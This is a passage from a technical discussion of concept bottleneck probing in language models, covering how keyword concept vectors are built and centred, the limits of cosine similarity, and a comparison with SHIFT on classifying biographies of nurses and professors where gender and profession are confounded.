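A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, keeps common words whole and splits many rarer ones. "Sabbatical" may therefore produce several activations, and the recipe keeps the last. In models like Pythia, information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's activation can depend on the whole word.

Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, also read the activation at the last token for the subjects of sentences. When the tokenizer splits "Berlin" into "Ber" and "lin", they use the activation at "lin". They cite earlier findings that MLPs in the middle layers add factual information about the subject at its final token. Reading the first token would be worse, since "Bill Gates" and "Bill of Rights" both begin with "Bill". A third option is to average the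 activations over all the tokens, as Chanin and colleagues do for the objects of their sentences.

The last-token rule depends on the model having combined the keyword's tokens into a single meaning. If a tokenizer split "triage" into "tri" and "age", the activation at the last token would start out as the embedding of "age", and later layers would have to turn it into a representation of the medical term. Pythia-70M has few layers for this. Chanin and colleagues used much larger models, Llama2-7b and GPT-J, and worked with subjects in full sentences.

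Another difficulty is that Pythia's tokenizer treats a word at the start of a text differently from the same word after a space, and nearly every word in a biography follows a space. Marks and colleagues do not say whether they put a space, or anything else, before the keyword. If they put nothing there, a one-token keyword is the first token in the text. Language models often produce unusually large activations at that position, where there is no earlier token to attend to. One-token keywords would then share a large component that keywords of two or three tokens lack.

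Marks and colleagues chose the next-to-last layer for their direct probes and used it again for the keywords. However, even if a probe can separate two sets of biographies at that layer, the activation over the bare word "hospital" may not resemble the activations for a text about hospital work. Later layers also help predict the next token, so the activation over "hospital" may partly represent the words that tend to follow it.

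Chanin and colleagues give some evidence that the final layer is a poor choice. They approximate the step from a subject (such as "Berlin") to an object ("Germany") with a linear function, then invert that function to get a direction for each object. On GPT-J, this method identified the right object 81% of the time with object activations from an intermediate layer, and 78% of the time with the final layer and only the first token of each object. About 98% of the test objects for GPT-J had a single token, so most of this small difference must come from the layer. On Llama2-7b the gap was larger, 81% against 74%, but the cause is less clear because many more objects had several tokens.

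### Why the vectors need centring

Marks and colleagues found that their keyword vectors had very high pairwise cosine similarities before they subtracted the average. This can happen if, for example, three keywords have the activations (10, 1, 0), (10, 0, 1) and (10, −1, −1), which share a large first number and differ only in the other two. Subtracting the average, (10, 0, 0), leaves (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, −1, −1).

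| Pair of keywords | Cosine before centring | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.99 | 0 |
| First and third | 0.98 | −0.71 |
| Second and third | 0.98 | −0.71 |

Before centring, a text that resembled one of these keywords would resemble all three almost equally, and its concept scores would be nearly identical.

Activations in real models have a similar shared component, and the resulting crowding is usually called *anisotropy*. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) models each activation as a vector μ, common to the whole layer, plus random noise. Citing measurements from Ethayarajh (2019), the paper notes that two random activations from the same layer often have a cosine above 0.5.

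The size of the effect depends on how long the individual part of an activation is compared with μ. Call that ratio r. If the individual parts are perpendicular to μ and to one another, two unrelated activations have a cosine of

cos = 1 / (1 + r²)

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) provides values for r. The researchers averaged the activations for each token in the vocabulary, then measured how far these averages lay from their common centre. In GPT-2, the typical distance was about 0.8 times the length of the centre vector in the early and middle layers, and 0.3 times at the last layer. The formula then gives cosines between unrelated tokens of about 0.61 and 0.92, respectively. In the newer Gemma-2, the ratio started above 1 and settled between 0.6 and 0.7 in the deeper layers, which implies cosines of roughly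 0.7. The researchers cite this offset as their reason for centring before computing cosine similarities.

Two other measures are common. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses the average cosine over 10,000 random pairs of code samples and the *mean-norm ratio*, which divides the length of the average vector by the average length of the vectors. A ratio near 1 means nearly all the vectors point the same way. For vectors of equal length, the squared ratio is approximately the average pairwise cosine.

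*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports an especially high mean-norm ratio of 0.950 for last-token activations from a 32-layer model, taken for 169 combinations of demographic attributes such as age and political party. The square of this ratio is 0.90, which equals the median pairwise cosine at layer 17.

Where one reads the vector can matter more than which model it comes from. *Lost in State Space* (2026) studied Mamba, a non-transformer model that keeps a running internal state as it processes text. For ten sentences on unrelated topics, the final states had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. When the researchers instead averaged the model's outputs over the tokens of each sentence, the similarity was 0.453. Mamba's internal state has no exact counterpart in Pythia, so the 0.9999 figure does not apply to Pythia. But Marks and colleagues also read their two kinds of vector differently,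 using one token for a keyword and an average over all tokens for a biography, so the component shared by the keyword vectors may differ from the one shared by the biography vectors.

They centred the keyword vectors but not the biographies' vectors, because this performed better. They do not say whether they judged performance on ambiguous or balanced data. If they used balanced data, they based the choice on information that a user with only ambiguous labels would not have.

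### What centring does not remove

Centring removes a component completely only if every keyword has the same amount of it. If the third vector in the example were (16, −1, −1), as might happen if one keyword had a different number of tokens from the others, the average would be (12, 0, 0) and the centred vectors would be (−2, 1, 0), (−2, 0, 1) and (4, −1, −1). The first two would then have a cosine of 0.8, although the parts that distinguish them have not changed. They would look similar only because both are below average on the first dimension, which has nothing to do with their meaning.

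A stronger treatment removes the dominant direction by subtracting each vector's component along it. In the modified example, this sets the first number to zero in all three vectors and restores the cosines of 0 and −0.71. Mu and Viswanath proposed a technique of this kind, called "all-but-the-top", in 2018. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) describes centring as analogous to it. That paper is about the vectors a model uses to score each possible next token, which had an average cosine of 0.518 with their own mean. For keyword vectors, centring and removing the dominant direction can give quite different results, as the example shows, and Marks and colleagues report only centring.

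Centring also makes each vector depend on the rest of the list. Let A be the average activation of the ten medical keywords and B the average of the ten academic ones. The overall average is (A + B) / 2, so after centring the medical keywords have the average

A − (A + B) / 2 = (A − B) / 2

and the academic keywords have the opposite, (B − A) / 2. The vector for "nurse" thus represents how "nurse" differs from a mixture of medical and academic words. If the academic half of the list were sports terms, the vector for "nurse" would be different. If all twenty keywords were medical, the subtraction would remove whatever they had in common, including the fact that they were medical. This is sensible when the task is to separate two known classes, and less so for someone who wants a reusable vector for "nurse".

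The same arithmetic applies to gender. Suppose the medical keywords average 0.3 along the gender direction and the academic keywords average −0.1. The overall average is 0.1, so centring shifts the two groups to 0.2 and −0.2, which are still 0.4 apart. Centring removes only what both halves of the list share, so it cannot remove an association between medical words and women.

Centring does not always improve comparisons either. *Readable, Faithful, Used* judged the fidelity of its vectors by a correlation. Centring raised this correlation from 0.185 to 0.301 when the researchers pooled all types of demographic group, but lowered it within each of the three types they checked, in one case from 0.455 to 0.375. They concluded that centring had put the types on a common scale without sharpening the differences within a type, and they decided not to use it. Separating nurses from professors is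 mainly a comparison between two groups of keywords, so centring is more likely to help there than in a task that depends on the difference between "hospital" and "clinic".

Finally, centred vectors always sum to zero:

c₁ + c₂ + … + c₂₀ = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a₂₀) − 20m = 0

The twenty vectors sum to zero, so they span at most 19 dimensions of Pythia-70M's 512-dimensional activation space. A biography's dot products with the twenty vectors also sum to zero, so any nineteen of them determine the last.

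Because the centred vectors sum to zero, centring also affects the cosines between keywords. If n centred vectors have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine must be −1/(n − 1), which is about −0.05 for twenty keywords and −0.5 for three. The −0.71 in the small example is therefore partly a result of having only three vectors, and does not indicate that the keywords have opposite meanings.

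### Vectors from labelled examples

The alternative to a keyword is a collection of examples with and without the concept. One can train a linear classifier on them and use its weights, as in the concept activation vectors that Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018 and that Yuksekgonul and colleagues later used for images. A simpler recipe, the *difference of means*, needs no classifier:

c = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

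The two recipes can give different vectors because a classifier accounts for how much the activations vary. Suppose the difference of means between texts with and without a concept is (1, 1), but the second coordinate has four times the variance of the first. The noisier coordinate is less useful for classification, so the best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 0.25) if the data are normally distributed with independent coordinates. The cosine between the two vectors is 0.86, an angle of about 31 degrees.

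Averaged activations seem to work nearly as well as a linear classifier for classification, but less well for changing a model's behaviour. Chanin and colleagues compared a linear classifier with vectors made by averaging the activations of all training subjects with the same object. On Llama2-7b, the averages identified the right object 70% of the time and the classifier 73%. The researchers also subtracted one concept's vector from the activations and added another's, so that the model would, for instance, place Paris in Germany. This succeeded in 55% of attempts with the averages and 69% with the classifier's vectors. Concept bottleneck probing only reads activations, so the classification result is the relevant one.

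The keyword recipe is close to the difference of means. Its average difference between medical and academic keywords, A − B, has the same form but uses ten words in place of each set of texts. The recipe is even closer to a steering method by Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), also called mean-centring, which subtracts the average of all training activations from the average over texts that show the target concept. The keyword recipe uses the activation of a single word in place of the average over those texts.

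A concept vector trained on labelled examples varies with the examples used. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured this variation for sixteen concepts, including "bird" and "town", in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*. For each concept, they had GPT-4o write 5,000 descriptions that fitted it and 5,000 that did not. They randomly sampled 1,000 of each, trained a logistic regression on a model's last-token activations and used its weights as the concept vector. They repeated this a thousand times per concept on two Llama-2 models and Gemma-7B. Vectors for the same concept had cosine similarities of about 0.8 to 0.9, or angles of roughly 26 to 37 degrees. They were generally more similar in deeper layers.

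Zhao and colleagues describe the variation as substantial. The problem is probably worse than their measurements show, because every sample came from one pool of texts by one writer, and examples from another source could move the vector further. To reduce the variation, they fitted a normal distribution to the thousand vectors and drew new vectors from near its centre. These had cosine similarities above 0.93 with one another and classified the descriptions about as well as the original vectors or better.

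A keyword vector has no sampling variation, since the same word, list and model always give the same result, but it may not be robust to changes in the wording or the list. A user who wrote "nurses", "nursing" or "registered nurse" instead, or added an eleventh medical term, would get a different vector. The closest equivalent of the resampling experiment would vary both the wording and the list, and Marks and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

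Labelled examples can also introduce the signal that a bottleneck is meant to exclude. In the simplified picture of the ambiguous set, an average nurse's biography is v + u and an average professor's is −v − u, where v is the direction for profession and u the direction for gender. The difference of means is 2v + 2u, which gives gender the same weight as profession. Keyword vectors don't pick up gender from labelled examples in this way, but they are still subject to the model's own associations between words and gender.

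Vectors built from separate, carefully labelled texts may contain such associations too. Zhao and colleagues found that in the two Llama-2 models, the vector for "village" was more similar to the vector for "bird" than to those for "fish" or "cat". They regard such overlaps as evidence that the models have captured real relationships between concepts. In a bottleneck, this overlap would be a nuisance, because a text about a village could raise the score for birds.

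### Putting the keyword in a sentence

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an Anthropic study, Lindsey (2025) added concept vectors to the activations of Claude models and tested whether the models could report them. His method for building the vectors avoids some of the problems with bare words. He placed each of fifty words, including "dust", "trumpets" and "secrecy", in the request "Tell me about {word}" and recorded the activation at the colon that opens the assistant's turn, just before the model's answer. From each activation he subtracted the average activation for a separate list of 100 words in the same request.

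A fixed sentence of this kind, often called a carrier sentence, has several advantages. The activation always comes from the same token, a colon, no matter how many tokens the keyword is split into. The keyword is never the first word of the text. "Tell me about" also favours reading the keyword as a noun, so "patient" would more likely mean a person in hospital, though "grant" could still mean several things. Subtracting the average removes most of what the request itself contributes to the activation.

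The separate baseline list changes what the vector represents. Lindsey's 100 words include "desks", "honey", "justice" and "galaxies", so subtracting their average compares each word with a broad mixture of topics. His fifty vectors do not have to sum to zero, and adding another target word does not change the existing vectors. With such a baseline, the medical vectors from the nurse and professor keywords would keep everything that separates medicine from galaxies and honey. The twenty vectors would probably also be more alike than under the original recipe, because they all concern educated professions and subtracting a general baseline would leave much of that shared content in.

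Lindsey supports the vectors by noting that adding them with enough strength makes a model's answers reflect the word. This shows that the direction affects the model's output, evidence that the recipe of Marks and colleagues lacks, but it does not show that texts about the concept have a high cosine similarity to the vector. At the colon, the model is about to talk about the word, so the vector may partly represent an upcoming answer on the topic. A model reading a biography that mentions a hospital in passing isn't about to give an answer about hospitals. Lindsey did compute cosine similarities between these vectors and activations over sentences, to track whether a model was representing a word it had been told to think about.

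The recipe also needs a model that answers requests, and Pythia-70M was not trained to do this. One could instead put the keywords in a phrase that suits the texts, such as "She works as a", but the pronoun would introduce gender. Subtracting the average over the keywords would remove the part of the pronoun's effect that is the same for every keyword, but not any change in how the model processes individual keywords.

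Lindsey also notes that the negative of such a vector has no obvious meaning, because the vector comes from one word and an average over many others rather than from a pair of opposites. When he injected the negatives, the models named words with no discernible pattern. A bottleneck has the same problem, because cosine similarities can be negative. If a biography scores −0.1 on "triage", it is on the opposite side of the list's average from "triage". With ten medical and ten academic keywords, that side is at least roughly the academic one, but with a general baseline it could be almost anything.

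## From similarity scores to a prediction

Marks and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the biographies' concept scores z, the cosine similarities between a biography's averaged activation x and the twenty concept vectors. This amounts to a linear probe with one added constraint.

Let ĉᵢ be the concept vector cᵢ divided by its own length, and let wᵢ be the classifier's weight for the i-th score. The output before the sigmoid is

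w₁(ĉ₁ · x)/|x| + … + w₂₀(ĉ₂₀ · x)/|x| + b = (q · x)/|x| + b

where q = w₁ĉ₁ + … + w₂₀ĉ₂₀

Concept bottleneck probing is therefore a linear probe on activations scaled to length 1, and its weight vector q must be a weighted sum of the concept vectors. The set of all such sums is the *span* of the concept vectors.

### What the constraint excludes

A linear probe on x/|x| could match the predictions of any bottleneck classifier by using the corresponding q. An unregularised probe trained to its optimum therefore fits the training data at least as well as the bottleneck does, so any advantage of the bottleneck can only be on new data.

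Unlike the probe in this ideal comparison, the direct probe that Marks and colleagues trained takes x without scaling. The bottleneck's boundary is q · x = −b|x|, which is a cone around q unless b is zero, so each classifier can represent some boundaries that the other cannot. Marks and colleagues trained both with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, for only one pass through the data, so either classifier may not have reached its best fit.

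To see what the constraint excludes, split x into a part s that lies in the span and a part t perpendicular to it. Since q · t = 0, the output is

(q · s) / √(|s|² + |t|²) + b

A signal that lies entirely in t can affect the output only through the length of x. A longer t shrinks all twenty scores by the same factor, which can change the prediction when b is not zero. For example, with q · s = 3 and b = −0.2, a text whose x has length 10 gets an output of 0.1, while one whose x has length 20 gets −0.05 and so falls in the other class. A signal that lies in the span can also affect the output through q · s.

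Twenty centred vectors span at most 19 of Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions. A random direction projected onto 19 dimensions keeps about √(19/512) ≈ 0.19 of its length, so even a gender direction with no special connection to the keywords would partly remain after projection.

Weakening the influence of gender may be enough. In the simplified picture, a biography is jv + gu + noise, where v is the direction for profession and u is the direction for gender. If v has length 1, u has length 2, the two are perpendicular, and the noise is equal in all directions, the best classifier for the ambiguous set has weights proportional to v + u. This gives profession a coefficient of α = 1 and gender a coefficient of β = 4, so a male nurse (j = 1, g = −1) scores 1 − 4 = −3 and the classifier labels him a professor.

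Suppose that projecting both directions onto the span keeps 0.8 of the profession direction's length and 0.2 of the gender direction's, about as much as a random direction would keep. Their lengths are now 0.8 and 0.4. If they are still perpendicular, the coefficients are α = 0.64 and β = 0.16, and the male nurse scores +0.48 (ignoring the division by |x|), which is on the correct side. The bottleneck helps here because the keywords preserve more of the profession signal than of the gender signal. If the medical keywords were associated with women strongly enough to make the projected gender direction longer than 0.8, the classifier would misclassify the male nurse again, and the error would not show up in the ambiguous data.

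Each additional keyword can add a dimension to the span. Because centring removes one dimension, it takes at least 513 keywords to span all 512 dimensions. Once the keywords span them all, the bottleneck no longer restricts q, which can be any vector.

A penalty on large weights could still favour some directions over others. Suppose training penalises the sum of the squared weights, and let e be one of the principal axes of the set of unit concept vectors. The smallest penalty for a q of length 1 along e is

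1 / [(ĉ₁ · e)² + … + (ĉ_N · e)²]

The less the keywords differ along a direction, therefore, the more the classifier is penalised for using it. A very long list of medical and academic words might still steer the classifier towards profession in this way, but the training data could override that preference if the penalty is weak.

### Whether to centre the text as well

The three keywords in the earlier example had the centred vectors (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, −1, −1), and their average before centring was (10, 0, 0). A text with the vector x = (10, 3, 0.5) has the same large first number as the keywords had before centring, and otherwise mostly resembles the first keyword.

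| Concept scores | First keyword | Second keyword | Third keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| x as it is | 0.29 | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| x minus the keyword average | 0.99 | 0.16 | −0.81 |

Subtracting the average makes every score 3.4 times as large, because the first number adds to the length of x but not to any of the dot products. If the factor were the same for every text, larger classifier weights could make up for it.

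But the factor varies from text to text. A text at (10, 0.3, 0.05) has the same mix of topics as the first text at a tenth of the strength. Without centring, its scores are also about a tenth as large: 0.03, 0.005 and −0.02. With centring, they are 0.99, 0.16 and −0.81, the same as for the first text. Centring therefore discards information about how strongly a text matches the keywords, which may be why Marks and colleagues got better results without it.

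The large shared component also makes the scores less sensitive to signals outside the span. If the first text had an extra component of length 1 in a fourth dimension, its score on the first keyword would fall from 0.986 to 0.937 with centring, but only from 0.287 to 0.286 without it.

Centring the texts requires choosing which average to subtract. If the biographies' shared component were (6, 0, 0), rather than (10, 0, 0) like the keywords', the first text would be at (6, 3, 0.5). Subtracting the keywords' average would leave (−4, 3, 0.5), which scores 0.60 on the first keyword. Subtracting the texts' own average would give a score of 0.99.

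Marks and colleagues say that they "normalize" the concept vectors but not the inputs. This could mean centring them or scaling them to unit length. Centring is more likely, since they use "normalization" for subtracting the mean a few lines earlier. Cosine similarity also already divides by both lengths, so scaling either vector beforehand could not have improved the results. If their program instead took the dot product of x with unit-length concept vectors, there would be no division by |x|, and the method would be an ordinary linear probe on x with q restricted to the span.

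### Averaging before or after the comparison

Marks and colleagues also tried computing the cosine similarities for each token and then averaging them, but they give no figures for this version. For a text with token activations h₁ to hₙ, the concept score becomes

zᵢ = ĉᵢ · (h₁/|h₁| + … + hₙ/|hₙ|) / n

The classifier is still a linear probe with its weight vector in the span, but its input is now an average of unit-length activations, so every token has equal weight. Averaging the activations before normalizing them gives more weight to tokens whose activations have larger norms.

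The order matters when the first token has an unusually long activation. Suppose the first of a text's ten tokens has activation (50, 0, 0) and the other nine have (10, 3, 0.5). The score on the first keyword is 0.19 if we average first and 0.26 if we compare first, because comparing first counts the long activation as only one token in ten. Without the first token, the score is 0.29 either way.

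Both versions dilute a word that appears once in eighty tokens. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) present evidence in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* that averaging loses useful information. They scored each token by its dot product with a concept vector trained on labelled examples. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of a concept's tokens in a set of labelled images scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without the concept. However, most images that contained the concept had at least one token above that threshold.

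Goldberg and colleagues therefore used only the highest-scoring tokens to decide whether a concept was present. With Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, this gave higher F1 scores than mean-pooling on all three text datasets in their main comparison: 0.64 versus 0.51 on PERSUADE, 0.70 versus 0.52 on El Capitan, and 0.45 versus 0.28 on GoEmotions.

A keyword bottleneck could similarly take the highest token score for each keyword. Signals perpendicular to the concept vectors would still affect the scores only through the lengths of the activations, but the classifier would no longer be linear in a single pooled vector. It is unclear whether the gain would carry over to keyword vectors, which may be noisier than vectors trained on labelled examples. The maximum of eighty noisy scores can be high by chance.

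### Reading the classifier's weights

Many different sets of the twenty weights give exactly the same predictions, so individual weights can't be read as explanations. A large positive weight on "triage", for example, does not show that triage counts as evidence for nursing.

Since the centred concept vectors sum to zero, the scores of any text satisfy

|c₁|z₁ + |c₂|z₂ + … + |c₂₀|z₂₀ = 0

One can therefore add any multiple of |cᵢ| to each weight wᵢ without changing a single prediction. In the three-keyword example, the lengths are 1, 1 and √2, and these three sets of weights are equivalent:

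| | First keyword | Second keyword | Third keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights B | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.71 |
| Weights C | 1 | −1 | −1.41 |

All three sets of weights give the text at (10, 3, 0.5) a score of 0.57. Weights A make the second keyword look irrelevant, while weights C make it look like evidence against the class. A penalty on squared weights would select B only because its weights are the smallest. If all the concept vectors had the same length, adding a constant to all twenty weights could make them all positive, so only the differences between weights would be meaningful.

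Dropping one keyword removes this exact ambiguity, but correlated scores cause a similar problem. If "hospital" and "clinic" get nearly the same score on every biography, the training data can determine the sum of their weights but not how to divide it between them. Weights of 3 and 0 would predict almost as well as 0 and 3, or 10 and −7. Two scores can be correlated even when their concept vectors are far apart. In the ambiguous set, the scores for "surgery" and "patient" may both be high for nurses and low for professors, and the pronoun "she" follows the same pattern.

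The combined vector q is better to inspect. Weights A, B and C all give q = (0, 2, 0), and in general two sets of weights that differ only by multiples of |cᵢ| have the same q. Someone with a vector for the gender direction could check whether the classifier uses gender by computing that vector's cosine similarity to q. This requires knowing which unintended signal to look for, but not having any biographies of male nurses.

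A single concept score can also combine several reasons for a match. Cosine similarity is a sum of products, one for each coordinate of the two unit-length vectors. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) transform the vectors with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent axes. Most coordinates are then close to zero and the axes are easier to interpret, so each product measures the meaning that two words share along one axis. The paper also proposes a test for which axes are statistically significant. For "nurse", this breakdown might show how much of a biography's score comes from medicine and how much from gender, provided that the two fall on separate axes.

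### Keywords as anchors

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, also describe inputs by their cosine similarities to a fixed set of reference points. They call the reference points *anchors* and the list of similarities a *relative representation*. They aim to make separately trained networks compatible. Two training runs of the same network can produce activations that differ mainly by a rotation, so a classifier trained on one set fails on the other. The angles between activations stay roughly the same, so the similarities to the anchors do too.

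Rotating, reflecting or rescaling the whole space does not change cosine similarities. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out that even rescaling each point independently leaves them unchanged. But adding the same vector to every activation does change them. Moschella and colleagues rely on the normalisation inside networks to keep activations centred. Pythia-70M's activations are evidently not centred, since the keyword vectors were nearly parallel before Marks and colleagues subtracted the vectors' average.

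Moschella and colleagues trained a classifier on English product reviews and applied it to Spanish ones, using a different language model for each language. Its F1 score was 44% with the raw activations. The score was 83% when they instead used similarities to anchor reviews translated between the two languages, and 79% when the anchors were parallel sentences from Wikipedia. If keyword vectors behave the same way, a classifier trained on one model's concept scores might work on another model's scores for the same keywords.

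When the model stayed the same, replacing its raw activations with similarities lowered F1 from 91.7% to 88.1% on a set of questions, from 98.6% to 97.4% on encyclopedia entries, and from 55.4% to 48.9% on predicting exact star ratings. More anchors can reduce this drop. With a frozen image model, accuracy rose steadily with the number of anchors, as expected if additional anchors widen the span.

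Moschella and colleagues suggest inspecting an anchor to get a sense of what its dimension means, which is how a user interprets a keyword's score. They leave open whether stop words such as "the" and "of" would make worse anchors than meaningful words. Their anchors are normally texts or images of the same kind as the inputs, and the same encoder processes both in the same way. A keyword, however, is a different kind of text from a biography, and the two are not encoded in the same way.

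### The case against cosine similarity

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that cosine similarities between learned vectors can be arbitrary. They study recommender systems that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Tripling the first coordinate of every item vector and dividing the first coordinate of every user vector by three keeps all the predictions the same but changes the cosine similarities between items.

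For example, items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Tripling the first coordinate gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a similarity of 0.8. Tripling the second instead gives −0.8. Under one common form of regularisation, these versions all fit the training objective equally well. Steck and colleagues find an allowed scaling in which every item has a similarity of zero to every other item. A second form of regularisation, which penalises the user and item vectors separately, fixes the scaling. They leave open whether the resulting similarities are the most meaningful.

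The same problem would undermine the claim that a bottleneck excludes whatever is perpendicular to its concept vectors. Suppose the vector for "nurse" is (1, 1) and the gender direction is (1, −1). They are perpendicular, so a bottleneck with only this keyword excludes gender. Tripling the first coordinate of both vectors raises their cosine similarity to 0.8, and most of the gender signal then passes through the bottleneck.

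Steck and colleagues prove their result only for linear models. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but do not test any. Pythia-70M does not have the same exact freedom to rescale, because it divides the activation by a measure of its size before each attention and MLP step. Stretching one coordinate would therefore change all the others, and later weights could not generally undo this. Still, next-token prediction determines how large each direction is, and the largest directions need not matter most to a word's meaning.

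*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues that the training objective is at fault. If training keeps every vector at length 1, arbitrary rescaling is no longer possible because it would change the lengths. The proof overlooks cases in which stretching one coordinate and shrinking another leaves all the lengths at 1, but the conclusion holds when enough items point in varied directions. Bouhsine disagrees with Steck and colleagues less than his title suggests, since they also say that cosine similarity itself is not the cause, and the first remedy they propose is to train with it.

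Bouhsine's reply does little to justify comparing keyword vectors from an ordinary language model by angle. He concedes that scaling vectors to unit length after training does not fix the angles between them, and he lists models trained without a unit-length constraint among the problem cases. By his criterion, CLIP's similarities are sound because its training uses unit-length vectors, but Pythia's training does not constrain activations in this way.

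*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple check for whether cosine similarity is reliable for a given text encoder. As a precaution, Steck and colleagues recommend standardising the data before or during training, but this can't help with a model that is already trained.

*Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) offers another option, the whitened inner product, which compares two centred vectors after rescaling the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. The result does not depend on how the coordinates were originally scaled, but whitening can amplify noise in directions that normally vary little. One could estimate the rescaling from unlabelled text and apply it to keyword vectors. Learned anchors are less suitable for a bottleneck, because training may change a vector so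 that it no longer represents its original keyword.

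## The test on biographies of nurses and professors

Whether twenty keywords keep more of the profession signal than of the gender signal depends on the model and can't be derived from the geometry of the method alone. Marks and colleagues tested this on two models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with more than two billion parameters. They trained all but one of the classifiers on the ambiguous set of male professors and female nurses, and tested all of them on the balanced set.

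On both models, concept bottleneck probing (CBP) was far more accurate than the direct linear probe. It was less accurate than the full version of SHIFT, the technique the experiment was meant to demonstrate.

### How SHIFT edits a classifier

A user of SHIFT starts from a trained direct probe, inspects the features it relies on, and removes those unrelated to the task.

The features come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues trained one SAE on the embeddings, the vectors that the model assigns to tokens before its first layer, and three more at each layer: one for the attention output, one for the MLP output and one for the activation. Each SAE rewrites a vector h as

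h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Here v₁, v₂ and so on are 32,768 learned directions, and each f is a number that measures how strongly its direction is present. For an activation in Pythia-70M, only about 50 to 110 of these numbers are above zero on average. The error term is whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. SHIFT then has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the probe's loss would change if each f were zero, and keep the features with a large effect. On Pythia-70M there were 67.
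2. Have a person judge each of these features by reading the texts on which it is most active and the tokens it makes the model more likely to predict. One feature was active on female-related words in women's biographies and promoted "husband" and "née", so the researchers marked it as irrelevant. Another was active on "RN" and "nurse", so they kept it. They marked 55 of the 67 as irrelevant.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero (*ablate* them) every time the model runs, so that neither the later layers nor the probe can use them.
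4. Optionally, retrain the probe on the ambiguous set, using activations from the edited model.

SHIFT requires less foresight than CBP, because the user only has to recognise an irrelevant feature and doesn't need to know in advance that gender is the problem. But SHIFT takes more work to set up. Marks and colleagues trained each of their Pythia SAEs on about two billion tokens, whereas CBP needs the model's activations for twenty words.

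### Results on Pythia-70M

Marks and colleagues compared CBP and SHIFT with several other methods. *Random ablation* removes 55 SAE features chosen at random. The two *skylines* ablate the 55 features or the 55 neurons that contribute most to accuracy on gender. They find these using the balanced set, which a real user would not have. A neuron here is a single coordinate of one of the model's vectors. The *oracle* is a direct probe trained on the balanced set with the correct profession labels.

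Each classifier's predictions were scored twice, once against the profession labels and once against the gender labels, counting "nurse" as a prediction of "woman" and "professor" as a prediction of "man". A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50% on gender. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest profession accuracy among the four profession-gender groups.

| Pythia-70M, balanced set | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
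|---|---|---|---|
| Direct probe | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Random ablation | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| CBP | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Feature skyline | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The direct probe classified gender more accurately than profession. The keyword bottleneck, trained on the same labels, raised profession accuracy by 21 points and nearly tripled worst-group accuracy. SHIFT did better still, and with retraining it came within a tenth of a point of the oracle. The table gives no margins of error, so that difference is not meaningful.

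The neuron skyline did worse than CBP even though it used the balanced set. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most responsible for predicting gender also help predict profession, so removing them damages both predictions. They also planned to run SHIFT on neurons with a human judge, but abandoned this because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. Human raters gave the SAE features most involved in this task an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, and the corresponding neurons 36.0.

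### Accuracy when gender and profession conflict

The averages can be split further with a little algebra. Let P be a classifier's accuracy on profession and G its accuracy on gender. Let a be its profession accuracy on male professors and female nurses, the groups it trained on, and b its profession accuracy on female professors and male nurses. In the first pair of groups, a prediction that is right about profession is also right about gender. In the second pair, a prediction that is right about profession is wrong about gender. With four equal groups,

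P = (a + b) / 2 and G = (a + 100 − b) / 2

and therefore

a = P + G − 50 and b = P − G + 50

For the direct probe, a = 61.9 + 87.4 − 50 = 99.3 and b = 61.9 − 87.4 + 50 = 24.5.

| Profession accuracy on Pythia-70M | Male professors, female nurses | Female professors, male nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct probe | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| CBP | 93.4% | 73.2% |
| SHIFT | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 95.1% | 91.1% |
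| Neuron skyline | 98.7% | 52.3% |
| Oracle | 92.4% | 93.6% |

The direct probe classified almost everyone correctly in the groups it had trained on, but misclassified about three quarters of the people in the other groups. CBP's accuracy was 6 points lower on the trained groups and 49 points higher on the others. Its worst group, at 67.7%, must be one of the two it hadn't trained on, so its accuracy on the other was about 78.7%.

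A user with only ambiguous data would see just the first column of this table, and would conclude that the direct probe was the better classifier. For some purposes that would even be correct. If a share s of the biographies belongs to female professors and male nurses, the two methods are equally accurate when

99.3(1 − s) + 24.5s = 93.4(1 − s) + 73.2s

which gives s ≈ 0.11. Below about 11%, the direct probe makes fewer mistakes overall, though nearly all women who are professors and men who are nurses will be among those it is liable to misjudge.

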